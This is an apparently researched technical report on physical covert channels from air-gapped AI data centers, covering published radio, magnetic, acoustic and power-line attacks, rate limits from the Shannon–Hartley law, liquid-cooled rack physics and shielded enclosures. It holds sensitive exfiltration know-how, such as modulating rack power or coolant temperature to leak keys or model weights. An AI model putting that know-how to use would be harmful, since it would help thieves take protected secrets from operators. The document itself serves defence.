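# Countermeasures against physical covert channels and their cost at data-center scale

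## What physical covert channels are and what stopping them means

A physical covert channel is a deliberate signal that leaves a computer through a physical effect not meant for communication, such as a radio emission, a magnetic field, sound, light, heat, or a ripple in the current on a power cable. These channels matter most for air-gapped computers, which have no network connection to the outside. Armed forces, banks and operators of critical infrastructure rely on air gaps, and Xiao, Feng and Han (2026), in *Turning GPU into an FM Radio*, note that OpenAI and Microsoft have reported air-gapped setups for critical AI infrastructure. Such a facility houses accelerators, the chips (often graphics processors, or GPUs) built for AI training and inference. Its secrets vary widely in size, from a cryptographic key that may be only 256 bits long to the weights of a large model (the numbers that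 make up the trained system), which often fill about a terabyte.

Butler Lampson coined the term "covert channel" in 1973 for communication paths not intended to carry information (Guri, *SATAn*, 2022). *BitJabber* (Zhan, Zhang and Koutsoukos) divides covert channels into logical and physical ones. In a logical channel, two programs usually share a processor, and one reads the traces the other leaves in the processor's internal state. A physical channel crosses the space between separate machines.

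Every physical covert channel has a sender, a medium and a receiver. The sender is malware on the isolated machine, or a hidden device. The medium carries the signal and may be air, a steel frame or a power cable. The receiver is a radio, microphone, camera or other sensor, and someone has to get it within range and then collect what it records. In *COVID-bit*, Guri (2022) therefore divides the attack into two tasks, infecting the target and maintaining a receiver nearby.

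Outside the laboratory, the infection of air-gapped networks is much better documented than the use of physical channels to get data out. The worm Agent.btz reached classified US military networks in 2008 on a USB drive, and Stuxnet got into industrial control systems the same way. Guri (2024), in *Mind The Gap*, counts more than 17 malicious frameworks aimed at air-gapped networks. One of them, USBCulprit, hid documents on USB drives that were then carried out by hand. For physical channels, *AiR-ViBeR* (2020) reports one claimed sighting, of laptops exchanging ultrasound in 2013. But a channel that leaves no network log would be hard to notice, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence of safety.

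### Deliberate signals and passive eavesdropping

Covert channels grew out of the older problem of emanations, energy that equipment gives off unintentionally and that may carry information about what it processes. In 1985 Wim van Eck showed publicly that an eavesdropper could reconstruct the picture on a screen from its stray radio waves. TEMPEST is the US and NATO name for the study and control of emanations that reveal information. *Mitigating Compromising Electromagnetic Emanations in TEMPEST-Compliant Equipment Design* (Talîmbă-Mengu, Stănculescu and colleagues, 2025) describes the typical TEMPEST adversary as passive, someone who picks up signals with an antenna and processes them.

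With a covert channel, the attacker controls the sender too. The malware can repeat a message, add error correction, wait for a quiet hour, or choose a frequency that the receiver detects well. Earlier measurements of the cable that links a disk to a computer's main board found no relation between the bits crossing it and its radio emission, so an eavesdropper learns nothing about the data. In *SATAn*, Guri nevertheless got data out of the same kind of cable by using software to vary how busy it was. Equipment can therefore be safe against eavesdropping in normal use and still serve as a transmitter. Shields, filters and distance act on the medium, so they weaken both unintended leaks and covert channels.

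Engineers measure this weakening in decibels (dB), a logarithmic scale for power ratios. Every 10 dB is a factor of ten, so 30 dB is a factor of a thousand and 60 dB is a factor of a million. When a signal passes through several barriers in a row, their decibels add.

### Rates and ranges that attacks have reached

A covert channel's range and data rate depend heavily on whether the attacker is limited to stock hardware. Malware has to use cables, memory chips and fans, which are poor transmitters, whereas a planted device has parts designed to transmit.

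The comparison in *BitJabber* covers most media for stock hardware. *TEMPEST-LoRa* gives the longest ranges at which off-the-shelf receivers picked up a signal. In that paper, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) made a video cable send packets that ordinary equipment for LoRa, a long-range, low-power radio standard, could decode. Most figures for planted transmitters come from *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a literature survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Rates are in bits per second (b/s), with kb/s for thousands and Mb/s for millions.

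| Medium | Malware on stock hardware | Planted transmitter | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio | 300 kb/s at close range; 100 kb/s through 15 cm of concrete; in other tests up to 21.6 kb/s, or up to 87.5 m | Whatever the hidden radio module can do | Zhan and colleagues; Sun and colleagues |
| Magnetic field | 133 b/s at about 10 cm; range tested to 35 cm | 100 b/s through 1 mm of aluminum | Xiao and colleagues; MIRI |
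| Sound | 0.25 b/s from fans; 230 b/s by ultrasound; up to 30 m with smartphones | 800 kb/s at 0.7 m and 180 kb/s at 6 m in air; 17 Mb/s through 63.5 mm of steel | Zhan and colleagues; *AiR-ViBeR*; MIRI |
| Light | 4 kb/s from a disk's indicator light; cameras can read indicator lights at tens or hundreds of meters | Mb/s over optical fiber (estimate) | Zhan and colleagues; Guri; MIRI |
| Power line | 1 kb/s to a receiver on the building's wiring | Several Mb/s | Zhan and colleagues; MIRI |

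Heat hardly competes. The thermal channel in the *BitJabber* comparison moved 8 bits an hour between two adjacent computers.

These are best cases, and the best rate and the best range rarely go together. Sun and colleagues reached 87.5 m outdoors with 24-bit messages, but in the same radio setting, reception fell sharply for messages longer than 40 bits. With a software-defined radio, a general-purpose receiver, they reached between 112 and 132 m. BitJabber's 300 kb/s was measured on a desktop computer with an older generation of memory, with the antenna placed where the signal was strongest. The signal was usable out to about 3 m with the usual metal case and to more than 8 m with a tempered-glass side panel. None of these measurements were made on a rack of servers.

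Results are also hard to reproduce in other laboratories. Zhan and colleagues repeated GSMem, an earlier channel that uses radiation from memory, at its published rate of 1,000 b/s. They got 4.7% of the bits wrong, compared with the 0.087% originally reported, and suspect that their cheaper radio and noisier office were the cause. Through the concrete wall, 38% of the bits were wrong, not far from the 50% expected from guessing. Yu, Fu and colleagues say that most demonstrations of memory-based channels assume ideal radio surroundings and a layout in which nothing moves.

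But a published figure can also be too low. *RAMBO* (Guri, 2024) also used radiation from memory and reached 1,000 b/s at up to 3 m; at 5,000 b/s and above, errors mostly exceeded 5%. BitJabber was 300 times as fast at close range, in large part because its receiver collected signal energy that the computer's clock spreads over many frequencies. New senders also keep appearing. *SPECTER* (October 2026) uses a computer's control over the power to its USB ports. Defenders need a limit that holds even for unpublished attacks, because if they design only against known ones, they will always be behind.

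### The limit on any channel, and the defender's four levers

Information theory supplies such a limit, the Shannon–Hartley law:

C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

Here C is the highest rate, in bits per second, at which any sender and receiver can reliably pass data over the channel. B is the width of the frequency band in hertz, S is the signal power at the receiver, and N is the power of the random noise in the same band. Real equipment usually achieves a rate below C.

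*ODINI* (2018) applies the Shannon–Hartley law to a slow magnetic channel that passes through ordinary radio shields. The sensor and the low frequencies limited the bandwidth to 50 Hz. For desktop and server computers, the maximum rate fell with distance from 300 b/s to 30 b/s, over distances of up to 1.5 m. These rates imply that the signal was about 18 dB above the noise in the best case and 3 dB below it in the worst. The signal of the memory channel in *RAMBO* also weakened with distance, from 38 dB above the noise at half a meter to 8 dB above it at 7 m, where only the 100 b/s setting still worked.

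The defender can act on each term of the formula:

- **Less signal.** Shields, filters and distance reduce S at the receiver.
- **More noise.** Jamming and acoustic masking raise N.
- **Less bandwidth.** A filter that passes only low frequencies shrinks B, and so does firmware that stops a fan from changing speed quickly.
- **No receiver.** The formula describes a link to a particular receiver. If guards and searches keep receivers out of range, there is no link.

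Monitoring limits the signal power S, because an attacker who must avoid detection has to transmit more weakly when the detector is more sensitive.

How much a given reduction in signal lowers C depends on how strong the signal was to begin with. If the signal is 30 dB above the noise, removing 10 dB lowers C by only a third, so a modest shield around a strong, close sender may achieve little. Once the signal is well below the noise, log₂(1 + S/N) is nearly equal to 1.44 × S/N, and every further 10 dB cuts the rate tenfold. MIRI points out that in this weak-signal case, if the noise is spread evenly over the band, N grows in proportion to B and the bandwidth cancels out of the formula. The rate then depends on the total signal power relative to the noise in each hertz, and narrowing the band helps only to the extent that it removes signal power.

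MIRI works an example at about the scale of a radio channel. Suppose an attacker can use a band 1 GHz wide and the defender wants to hold the rate to 1 kb/s. Then C/B is one millionth, and

S/N = 2^0.000001 − 1 ≈ 0.0000007,

which puts the signal about 62 dB below the noise. (Holding the same band to 1 Mb/s takes about 32 dB.) The defender can divide the work. If the signal would otherwise arrive 20 dB above the noise across the band, the whole task is 82 dB, and 50 dB of shielding plus 32 dB of added noise would do it.

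### Stopping all leakage, or bounding its rate

Whether 1 kb/s is good enough depends on the size of the secret. At that rate, a 256-bit key takes about a quarter of a second to leak, while a terabyte of weights, which is 8 trillion bits, takes about 250 years. At 1 Mb/s, the weights take about three months. They would take ten months of continuous sending at BitJabber's 300 kb/s, with an antenna beside the machine, and a little over five days at the 17 Mb/s that a planted transducer sent through steel.

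Countermeasures can have two different goals. One is to limit the data rate so that large secrets cannot leave in any useful time. MIRI argues for this goal in the context of international agreements on AI, where inspectors would monitor a data center that belongs to someone else. It would tolerate a few kb/s because it considers that rate useless for joining sites into one synchronized training run, and because even a model of 70 billion parameters, at one byte each, would take more than three years to leak at 5 kb/s. The arithmetic is correct, but the claim that retrofitted defenses can keep real facilities under such a limit is based on a three-week survey. MIRI expects that anyone relying on its example design would first want to build and attack a prototype.

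The other goal is to stop all leakage, which is necessary to protect a key. Strictly, this is impossible, since C reaches zero only when S does, so in practice the goal is a rate so low that the key expires before it has fully leaked. For a 256-bit key that lasts a year, the rate has to stay below about eight millionths of a bit per second. In a 1 GHz band, that requires a signal some 143 dB below the noise, about 80 dB lower than the 1 kb/s bound requires. Even the thermal channel, at 8 bits an hour, would leak the key in 32 hours. Replacing keys frequently relaxes the requirement, but it remains far stricter than the requirement for protecting weights.

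A bound on the leak rate must also cover the whole facility. In a reference cluster of 36,864 accelerators, arranged in 512 racks of 72, a leak of 1 kb/s per rack adds up to 512 kb/s if the attacker can receive every rack separately. At that rate, the terabyte leaks in six months. The two goals can also become one, because an attacker who already holds an encrypted copy of the weights needs only the key.

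### Three adversaries

The simplest case is an outside listener who has malware on stock hardware and a receiver beyond the fence. The malware needs few privileges. BitJabber and COVID-bit both ran as ordinary user programs, and Guri kept the error rate in *RAMBO* below 1% from inside a virtual machine, though heavy work elsewhere on the same computer could disrupt the signal. The listener may not need to come near the site, because a third party's LoRa gateway in the neighborhood could pick up the packets and forward them over the internet, as Sun and colleagues point out. Their signal was still readable 15 m away through a 30 cm exterior concrete wall. Distance and shielding help most against this adversary, because the sender is weak and the attacker cannot improve it.

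Distance offers little protection against an insider who carries a receiver. In *COVID-bit*, Guri sent up to 1,000 b/s to a phone with a small antenna at ranges of 2 m and more. An employee, contractor or visitor could carry such a phone. *SmartAttack* (2025) uses a smartwatch as the receiver. At these ranges, even magnetic channels become relevant. But an insider who can touch the machines often has a faster way to take data out. Guri cites a worker who removed submarine design data on a memory card hidden in a peanut butter sandwich. A covert channel is most useful to someone who can stand near a computer but cannot plug anything into it.

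The third adversary is a supplier who planted a transmitter before delivery. *USBee* (Guri, Monitz and Elovici, 2016) gives the example of COTTONMOUTH, a radio transmitter hidden in USB hardware and listed in a leaked US National Security Agency catalog. The planted-transmitter column of the table applies to this adversary, who can pick whichever medium the defender has neglected, such as the steel of the racks or the power cables. MIRI assumes an even harder opponent, a state that owns the facility and hides devices where it expects a trained inspector to miss them. MIRI thinks layers of imperfect detection can defeat that opponent because it loses if inspectors catch it once. The same layers help a company guarding a key much less, because finding the transmitter after the key has leaked does not make the key secret again.

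## How liquid cooling and dense racks change what leaks

Most published attacks used a desktop computer or a single server, with fans, plug-in memory and an ordinary power supply. In an AI data center of 2026, each rack holds 72 accelerators and gives up most of its heat to water. These differences remove some of the senders that malware relied on, strengthen others and add a few new ones.

### A liquid-cooled rack

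NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72 puts 72 accelerators and 36 general-purpose processors in one rack. Lenovo, which sells a version, lists a power draw of 135 kW with peaks of up to 155 kW. It says water removes about 90% of the heat and air 10%, though another Lenovo page gives 118 kW for water and 18 kW for air, or about 87% and 13%. Coolant flows through metal plates on the processors, accelerators and switch chips. Drives and optical modules still need air, so each of the 18 compute trays (flat servers that slide into the rack) has eight small fans, for a total of 144 tray fans per rack.

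A busbar, a thick copper rail at the back of the rack, feeds the trays at about 50 volts. At that voltage, a 135 kW load draws 2,700 amperes. Links between the accelerators in a rack are also copper. NVIDIA counts more than 5,000 cables with a combined capacity of 130 terabytes per second, or roughly 200 gigabits per second each. Links between racks use optical fiber, and Cisco counts 144 ports of 400 gigabits per second on each rack for the network that joins accelerators across racks.

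According to NVIDIA's datasheet of June 2026, the compute and switch trays of the successor, Vera Rubin, have no fans and are cooled entirely by liquid. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* sizes the cooling for 227 kW per rack, and GIGABYTE's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* lists up to 240 kW. The unit that converts the rack's incoming power still has variable-speed fans, according to Flex's *Power shelf for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, although NVIDIA's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* describes a machine with "no fans anywhere in the system".

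The power shelf in GIGABYTE's Vera Rubin NVL72 rack takes alternating current at 346 to 480 volts, and the busbar behind it runs at 54 volts and is rated for 5,000 amperes, according to the company's *AI DLC Rack NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*. In 2025 NVIDIA announced plans to supply later racks with 800-volt direct current. A one-megawatt rack would need more than 18,000 amperes at 54 volts, but 1,250 amperes at 800 volts.

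### The reference cluster

The reference cluster has 36,864 accelerators in GB300 racks. The racks form 64 pods of eight racks each, and each pod is installed and cabled as one unit. Vendors already design for clusters of this size. Cisco, for example, describes a GB300 network that can grow to 73,728 accelerators.

The power and cooling totals for 64 pods are extrapolated from a table in Yang (2025), *Advancements in AI Factory with NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra*, which stops at 16 pods. They cover the racks but not the building's cooling plant. The rack dimensions, 0.6 by 1.2 m, come from Norton (2025), *Case Study*. For eight racks, NVIDIA's *Network Logical Architecture* lists 2,304 cables in the network that joins the accelerators, half of them between switches. A cluster of 64 pods needs another layer of switches, and the count below assumes that this layer adds 1,152 cables per pod. It also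 assumes eight fibers per cable, a ratio derived from Corning's trunk and patch-cord counts for a similar network.

| Quantity | One pod | 64 pods | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racks | 8 compute, 10 support | 512 compute, 514 support | Yang, trend extended |
| Sustained power | 1.25 MW | 78 MW | Yang, 16-pod figure times four |
| Peak power | 1.35 MW | 85 MW | Yang, 16-pod figure times four |
| Coolant flow | 1,000 liters/min | 64,000 liters/min | Yang, times 64 |
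| Airflow | 15 m³/s | 970 m³/s | Yang, times 64 |
| Floor area | 36 m² | 3,000 m² | Assumption: two rows of ten cabinets, 1.8 m aisles, 30% extra for walkways in the total |
| Main coolant pipe | 80 m | 5 km | Assumption: one supply and one return pipe per pod, 40 m each |
| Copper cables inside racks | 40,000 | 2.6 million | NVIDIA's count per rack |
| Optical cables between accelerator racks | 3,456 | 221,000 | NVIDIA, plus the assumed extra layer |
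| Fibers in those cables | 28,000 | 1.8 million | Assumption: eight per cable |

Storage and management networks would add more cables. With Vera Rubin racks, the cluster would need about 160 MW, since Supermicro allows 5 MW for every 16 racks.

### Sound, coolant, current and radio

Liquid cooling weakens the fan-noise channel most, although that channel was already very slow, because a Vera Rubin compute tray has no fans for malware to speed up. The power shelves control their own fans, so malware could influence those only indirectly, by changing the load. The GB300 cluster still has about 74,000 tray fans. Removing fans also helps an attacker who plants a sound transmitter, because its signal is easier to pick up in a quiet hall. NVIDIA puts the noise in traditional halls at 85 decibels or more, much of it from fans. The benefit to the attacker is probably smaller for ultrasound than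 for audible sound.

Coolant gives malware something new to vary, because a rack that works harder warms the water leaving it. Pumped water carries heat much faster than the air between two desktop computers. In a GB300 rack, the coolant warms by about 14°C on its way through. If one rack varies its power by 10%, its outlet temperature changes by 1.4°C, and the mixed water from all eight racks in the pod by 0.17°C. Suppose a sensor on the return pipe averages over ten seconds, which gives a bandwidth of 0.05 Hz, and has a random error of 0.05°C. The Shannon–Hartley limit is then

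C = 0.05 × log₂(1 + (0.17/0.05)²) ≈ 0.18 b/s.

At that rate, a 256-bit key would leak in 24 minutes, and a terabyte of weights would take more than a million years. The sensor values are assumptions, and ordinary load changes in the other seven racks would lower the rate.

The sensors an attacker needs may already be in place. In Yang's design, the data link between the cluster's management software and the building's carries the temperature, flow and pressure of each coolant distribution unit (a cabinet of pumps and heat exchangers). NVIDIA (2025) expects customers to connect the building management system to the edge of the cluster's network. An attacker who has broken into the building system could therefore read the signal from its logs, without a radio or a microphone. Malware that controlled pumps or valves could also signal by varying flow and pressure, which change faster than temperature.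 Official guidance does not yet cover this. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, leaves power and cooling controls to a separate effort.

Water can also carry signals from planted devices. MIRI describes water-filled pipes as excellent guides for sound but found few strong experiments. It also estimates that a hidden transmitter applying 10 millivolts to the coolant could send hundreds of kb/s through a 2 m column of water. Its calculation gives a limit of 1.5 Mb/s, but its inputs, a bandwidth of 100 kHz and a signal 34 dB above the noise, give 1.1 Mb/s. The estimate includes only thermal noise, and a rack full of power converters would add much more.

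Training makes changes in power draw visible much farther away. The accelerators compute a step, exchange results and start again, so their loads rise and fall almost in unison. A 10% drop across all 512 racks cuts the site's draw by about 7 MW, compared with 14 kW for a single rack. Vera Rubin racks contain capacitors to cushion such swings, but Flex lists an energy buffer of a little over 1,200 joules for its power shelf, which covers only about 11 milliseconds of full output. Swings that last for seconds therefore largely reach the transformers and the substation.

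The same currents create magnetic fields, which at low frequencies pass through ordinary radio shields. At 227 kW and 54 volts, a rack draws about 4,200 amperes, so a 1% change in load shifts the current by 42 amperes. The fields of the supply and return conductors mostly cancel, but if the two are 2 cm apart, that shift still changes the field 1 m away by about 0.17 microtesla. This is about 0.3% of the Earth's field, which a good magnetometer can easily detect. An 800-volt supply would cut the current for the same power by a factor of 15, at least up to the point where the rack converts it to the low voltages that chips need.

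Dense racks can reduce some radio leaks and increase others. In a GB300 accelerator, the memory sits in the same package as the chip, so the wires between them are short and should radiate less than the plug-in memory that BitJabber used. But the copper links between accelerators are numerous and very fast. At 200 gigabits per second, with the usual four signal levels, their main energy extends to about 50 GHz, where the wavelength is 6 mm and even a narrow gap in a door can leak. The test results that MIRI cites for high-grade enclosures stop at 10 GHz. The cables are shielded and the data on them looks much like noise, but malware could still signal by varying how busy they are, as in Guri's disk-cable experiment.

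How strongly such a rack radiates is an open question. MIRI's May 2026 survey cites no measurements of an accelerator rack, for radio or any other channel. It also doesn't cover emissions from the copper links, the use of pumps and valves to send signals, or coolant temperature as a signal. Its figures come from ordinary computers, bench experiments and calculations, so an operator who needs a number for a particular rack would have to measure it.

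### Whether thousands of machines hide one another

A large cluster might seem to protect itself, since each machine's signal competes with the emissions of thousands of others. Suppose a distant receiver gets equal power from each of M racks. One rack is sending, and the rest emit random noise across the same band. Then

S/N = 1/(M − 1).

With 512 racks, one rack's signal is 27 dB below the noise, and the signal from one accelerator among 36,864 is 46 dB below. Both fall short of the 62 dB needed to hold a 1 GHz band to 1 kb/s. Masking alone would still allow up to about 2.8 Mb/s from the rack and 39 kb/s from the accelerator.

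Those figures also assume that the receiver cannot tell the machines apart, but often it can. The signal from a rack 1 m from an antenna is 400 times (26 dB) as strong as the signal from an identical rack 20 m away, so the interference at an insider's phone comes mainly from the nearest few racks. Two clocks with the same nominal rate may also differ by 50 parts per million, which is 40 kHz at 800 MHz, and a narrow filter can separate them. (Clocks that deliberately vary their frequency make this harder, though BitJabber's receiver worked with one.) A meter on one rack's power feed avoids nearly all of the masking. Because training repeats the same steps, a receiver that has learned the pattern can subtract part of the background.

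When malware runs on many machines, neighboring racks that would otherwise add noise can send the signal too. If all 512 racks send the same message, the received power rises by 27 dB when their waves do not line up and by 54 dB when they do, because the amplitudes then add. Lining up radio waves is very hard, because one cycle at 1 GHz lasts a nanosecond and signals from different parts of a hall arrive at different times. Changes in power draw are much easier to line up, since they last for tenths of a second and training already keeps the accelerators in step. Ten on-off changes a second would carry about 10 b/s, enough to leak a key in half a minute, while the terabyte would take some 25,000 years. The operator's meters would also register the pattern.

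Masking helps against a distant listener with one infected machine, but it depends too much on the attacker's position and choices to count toward the decibels of protection a defense must guarantee.

### Metal around a water-cooled pod

Water helps the defender most by making metal enclosures practical. Air cooling needs large openings, and radio waves can leave through them. A GB300 pod's 15 m³/s of air carries away about 0.29 MW, which is 13% of the heat from the compute racks and all of the heat from the support racks. If air removed the whole 1.25 MW at the same temperature rise, the pod would need about 64 m³/s. At an assumed air speed of 2.5 m/s, the intake and exhaust would together take up 51 m², as much area as all four walls of a box around the pod. The actual airflow needs 12 m², and the coolant fits through two pipes about 10 cm wide.

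MIRI lists airflow as one reason pod enclosures would have trouble matching the roughly 100 dB of the best existing shields, and its example design uses cheaper, weaker shielding. But operators can eliminate most of the remaining air openings. A rear-door heat exchanger, a radiator on the back of a rack, transfers heat from the exhaust air to water, and Supermicro offers one for Vera Rubin. The air can then circulate inside the metal enclosure while pipes carry the heat out. Vera Rubin servers also have sealed front panels, while air-cooled servers have perforated ones.

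The enclosure still needs other openings. MIRI counts 64 power cables per pod, and in the reference cluster, 1,152 optical cables containing more than 9,000 fibers in total connect each pod to the rest of the network. The pipes also need treatment where they cross the shield, because both the metal and the water conduct electricity.

A sealed pod would also overheat quickly if its cooling water stopped flowing. At 0.29 MW, the air in a pod of about 60 m³ would warm by roughly 4°C per second until the surrounding metal began to absorb the heat, so the racks would need to shut down automatically within seconds.

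## Shielded enclosures for racks, rooms and buildings

Because most of the heat now leaves through water pipes, an operator can enclose a rack, a pod or a whole hall in a metal box. The box's shielding depends on the signal's frequency and on how well the box's joints conduct. The thickness of the metal matters much less, except against very low-frequency signals.

### Reflection, absorption and skin depth

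Shielding effectiveness is the number of decibels by which a shield weakens a field at a given frequency. Naval Facilities Engineering Command's *Radio Frequency Shielded Enclosures* (1988), a handbook for US military construction, calculates it as reflection loss plus absorption loss, with a correction for waves that reflect repeatedly inside the metal. The correction is negligible once absorption loss exceeds about 10 dB.

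Metal reflects most of a radio wave at its surface because the ratio of the electric to the magnetic field is much lower in metal than in air. The ratio is 377 ohms in air and about 0.03 ohms in steel at 800 MHz. By the usual formula for a metal sheet, reflection alone attenuates the wave by about 70 dB at this frequency, which is why even foil can make a good radio shield.

The rest of the wave drives currents in the metal, and these turn its energy into heat. Over each skin depth δ, the field shrinks to 37% of its strength, a loss of 8.7 dB:

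δ = √(ρ / (π f μ))

Here ρ is the metal's resistivity, f is the frequency, and μ is the magnetic permeability, a measure of how strongly the metal concentrates a magnetic field. MIRI gives a skin depth of about 7 micrometers for mild steel at 800 MHz, the frequency of the memory signal in BitJabber. One millimeter of steel is therefore about 140 skin depths thick and absorbs about 1,200 dB, far more than any instrument could measure.

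At 1 kHz the same sheet does much less. Assume a resistivity of 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ ohm-meters and a permeability 200 times that of air, both typical of mild steel:

δ = √(1.6 × 10⁻⁷ / (π × 1,000 × 200 × 4π × 10⁻⁷)) ≈ 0.45 mm

At 1 kHz the sheet is only 2.2 skin depths thick and absorbs 19 dB. Reflection adds little against a magnetic field at this frequency, because the 377-ohm ratio of electric to magnetic field holds only beyond the near field. The near field extends to the wavelength divided by 2π, which is 6 cm at 800 MHz but 48 km at 1 kHz, so the whole site lies inside it. Close to a busbar the field is mainly magnetic and its ratio is much nearer to that of the metal, so the sheet reflects less of it.

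### Slow magnetic fields

Ordinary sheet metal barely weakens magnetic fields below about 50 Hz. *ODINI* reports a loss of 5 dB or less for boxes with walls 0.5 to 3 mm thick. In the attack it describes, malware switches the processor's load on and off, and a nearby sensor picks up the changing magnetic field of the supply current.

ODINI showed that a computer's magnetic field can escape a Faraday cage (a metal enclosure meant to block radio waves), but it did not measure a data rate through the cage. MIRI's summary of ODINI, 40 b/s at 1.5 m through a Faraday cage, combines separate results. A Raspberry Pi, a small single-board computer, sent 41 b/s without errors over 10 cm. Three larger computers sent 40 b/s without errors at 5 cm or less, but at 20 cm, 20 to 30% of the bits were wrong. At 1 m, the dependable rate was 1 b/s, with error rates between 0 and 20% depending on the computer.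 The 1.5 m figure is the greatest distance at which the sensor registered a server's signal. In the cage experiment, the computer sent a single 4.7 Hz tone, which was 4.8 dB above the noise at 1 m.

*MAGNETO* (Guri, Daidakulov and Elovici, 2018) used the magnetic sensor of an ordinary phone as the receiver, and the channel worked with the phone inside a Faraday case. The paper gives 0.2 to 5 b/s at up to about 12 cm, while MIRI quotes 5 b/s at 12.5 cm.

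Better equipment could improve on both results, but not by much, because only low frequencies get through the metal, and they provide little bandwidth. MIRI cites measurements in which fields below 200 Hz passed through 1 cm of copper about equally well, while none of the field got through at 100 kHz. Even at 300 b/s, the theoretical limit for ODINI's sensor at close range, a terabyte of weights would take about 850 years. A 256-bit key would take less than a second at that rate and about four minutes at 1 b/s.

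Distance weakens the signal faster than it does with radio. The field of a compact source falls with the cube of the distance, or 18 dB per doubling. Next to a tall busbar, it falls roughly with the square, or 12 dB per doubling. An accelerator rack carries far more current than a desktop computer, so the range in an AI hall would probably exceed that in either experiment.

Magnetic alloys can block some of the low-frequency magnetic field that steel lets through. Mu-metal, an alloy of nickel and iron, has such a high permeability that magnetic field lines run along the sheet instead of crossing it. At 20 Hz, 1 mm of mild steel absorbs less than 3 dB, while the same thickness of an alloy with a permeability of 20,000 would absorb about 15 dB. *ODINI* describes rooms built from several layers of such plates as expensive and weighing several tons, and says that even these rooms have difficulty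 blocking low frequencies. Moving the nearest possible receiver from 1 m to 2 m away weakens the signal about as much as 1 mm of the alloy does. An operator who only has to protect weights can ignore this channel, but a server holding keys needs the alloy, the extra distance or both.

### Performance classes

US specifications sort shielded enclosures into a few classes. Three of the classes in the table come from Krieger Specialty Products' *Radio Frequency Interference (RFI) Shielding Principles* (2015), a guide from a maker of shielded doors. The 60 dB class comes from NAVFAC's *TEMPEST [Demountable] [Transportable] [Modular] Radio Frequency Interference (RFI) Shielded Enclosure* (2026), a construction contract template from the Navy command that wrote the handbook.

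| Class | Radio waves | Magnetic fields | Usual construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 dB (NSA 73-2A) | 50 dB, 100 MHz to 1 GHz | 10 dB at 1 kHz, 40 dB at 1 MHz | Foil or conductive textile |
| 60 dB (NAVFAC) | 60 dB, up to 18 GHz | 20 dB at 10 kHz, 50 dB at 10 MHz | Bolted panels |
| 80 dB (MIL-STD-188-125-1) | 80 dB, 20 MHz to 1 GHz | 20 dB at 10 kHz, 70 dB at 20 MHz | Welded steel or bolted panels |
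| 100 dB (NSA 94-106) | 100 dB, 100 MHz to 10 GHz | 20 dB at 1 kHz, 56 dB at 10 kHz, 100 dB at 1 MHz | Bolted modular or welded rooms |

The frequency limits of a shielding class matter as much as its decibel rating. The 80 dB standard is meant to protect military electronics from the electromagnetic pulse of a high-altitude nuclear explosion, and it requires nothing above 1 GHz. The 100 dB class requires only 20 dB against a 1 kHz magnetic field, about what 1 mm of steel absorbs. The main signal energy in the copper links between accelerators extends to about 50 GHz, which is above the range that any of the four classes covers.

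NSA 94-106, *Specification for Shielded Enclosures* (1994), rates a whole enclosure by its lowest reading, so a 100 dB rating requires at least 100 dB at every test point. Testers measure around every door frame, duct and filter and at every accessible joint.

The earlier example, a 1 GHz radio channel held to 1 kb/s, needs 82 dB in total. An 80 dB enclosure provides all but 2 dB of that, and a 100 dB enclosure exceeds it by 18 dB. If the attacker can receive all 512 racks separately, holding their combined rate to 1 kb/s raises the requirement by 27 dB to 109 dB, which is 9 dB more than the best class provides. Keeping a key safe for a year takes about 163 dB, far more than any enclosure in the table provides.

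### Why joints matter more than thickness

Currents flow across the surface of a shield. If a slit blocks their path, they go around it, and the slit radiates much like an antenna. Its length matters far more than its width. For a slit of length L in thin metal, shorter than half the wavelength λ, a common rule of thumb is

shielding effectiveness ≈ 20 log₁₀(λ / 2L).

At 800 MHz, a slit 1 cm long limits the shield at that spot to about 25 dB of attenuation, even though the steel beside it could absorb 1,200 dB. At 10 GHz, the same slit leaves less than 4 dB. The shield keeps 60 dB at 800 MHz only if the slit is shorter than 0.2 mm. Continuous contact along every joint reduces this leakage, while thicker metal does little.

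The metal side panel of an ordinary computer case cut BitJabber's range from more than 8 m to about 3 m. If the signal falls with the square of the distance, the panel weakened it by only about 9 dB.

The handbook from Naval Facilities Engineering Command ranks doors as the main limit on real enclosures, followed by bolted or gasketed seams, metal conductors passing through the wall, and finally air ducts, vents and drains. Doors rank first because they are the largest openings and daily use damages them. Most rely on rows of springy metal fingers that press against the frame, and an Army study found that some types can lose as much as 15 dB of shielding in four months. Sliding doors that inflate a seal perform best but typically take seven seconds or more to open.

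A foil-lined room can block far less than its foil's rating suggests. In Compliance Magazine's *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design, Part 2* compares measurements from two real facilities. One followed NSA 94-106. The other had foil-lined walls of the kind that US guidance recommends for rooms holding intelligence material, along with a shielded floor and ceiling, shielded doors, power filters and treated pipes and ducts. The first facility outperformed the second by an average of at least 55 dB and by up to 80 dB. In the manufacturer's tests on small samples, the foil that such projects usually use blocks more than 100 dB from 100 MHz to about 1.5 GHz. The article attributes the second facility's weaker shielding partly to its windows and to the foil itself, which blocks less at higher frequencies. The gap between the facilities would probably have been wider once the room was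 finished, because crews had yet to screw the final layer of drywall through the foil. Hangers for pipes and ducts can also add hundreds or even thousands of holes in a ceiling. The comparison covers only two facilities, measured at slightly different frequencies, and the second facility's owner had asked for just 10 to 30 dB.

### Shielding a server, a rack or a pod

A server chassis is already a metal box, but it is better treated as extra shielding than as the main barrier. In a GB300 rack, more than 5,000 copper cables connect the trays, and every conductor that leaves a tray can carry a signal past the tray's shield. GB300 trays also need openings for fans, although Vera Rubin trays do not. To tighten the chassis, an operator would have to modify the hardware of 9,216 compute trays in the reference cluster, for a gain of perhaps 10 or 20 dB.

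A shielded rack keeps the copper links inside the shielding. ETS-Lindgren's *Model 5261-1 Shielded Rack Enclosure* (2026) describes a painted steel cabinet with shielded front and rear doors, shipped fully assembled on wheels. The cabinet offers 80 dB of shielding at most of the listed frequencies up to 5 GHz, 70 dB at 7 GHz and 60 dB at 10 GHz. The datasheet lists 50 dB for electric fields at 10 kHz and gives no figure for magnetic fields.

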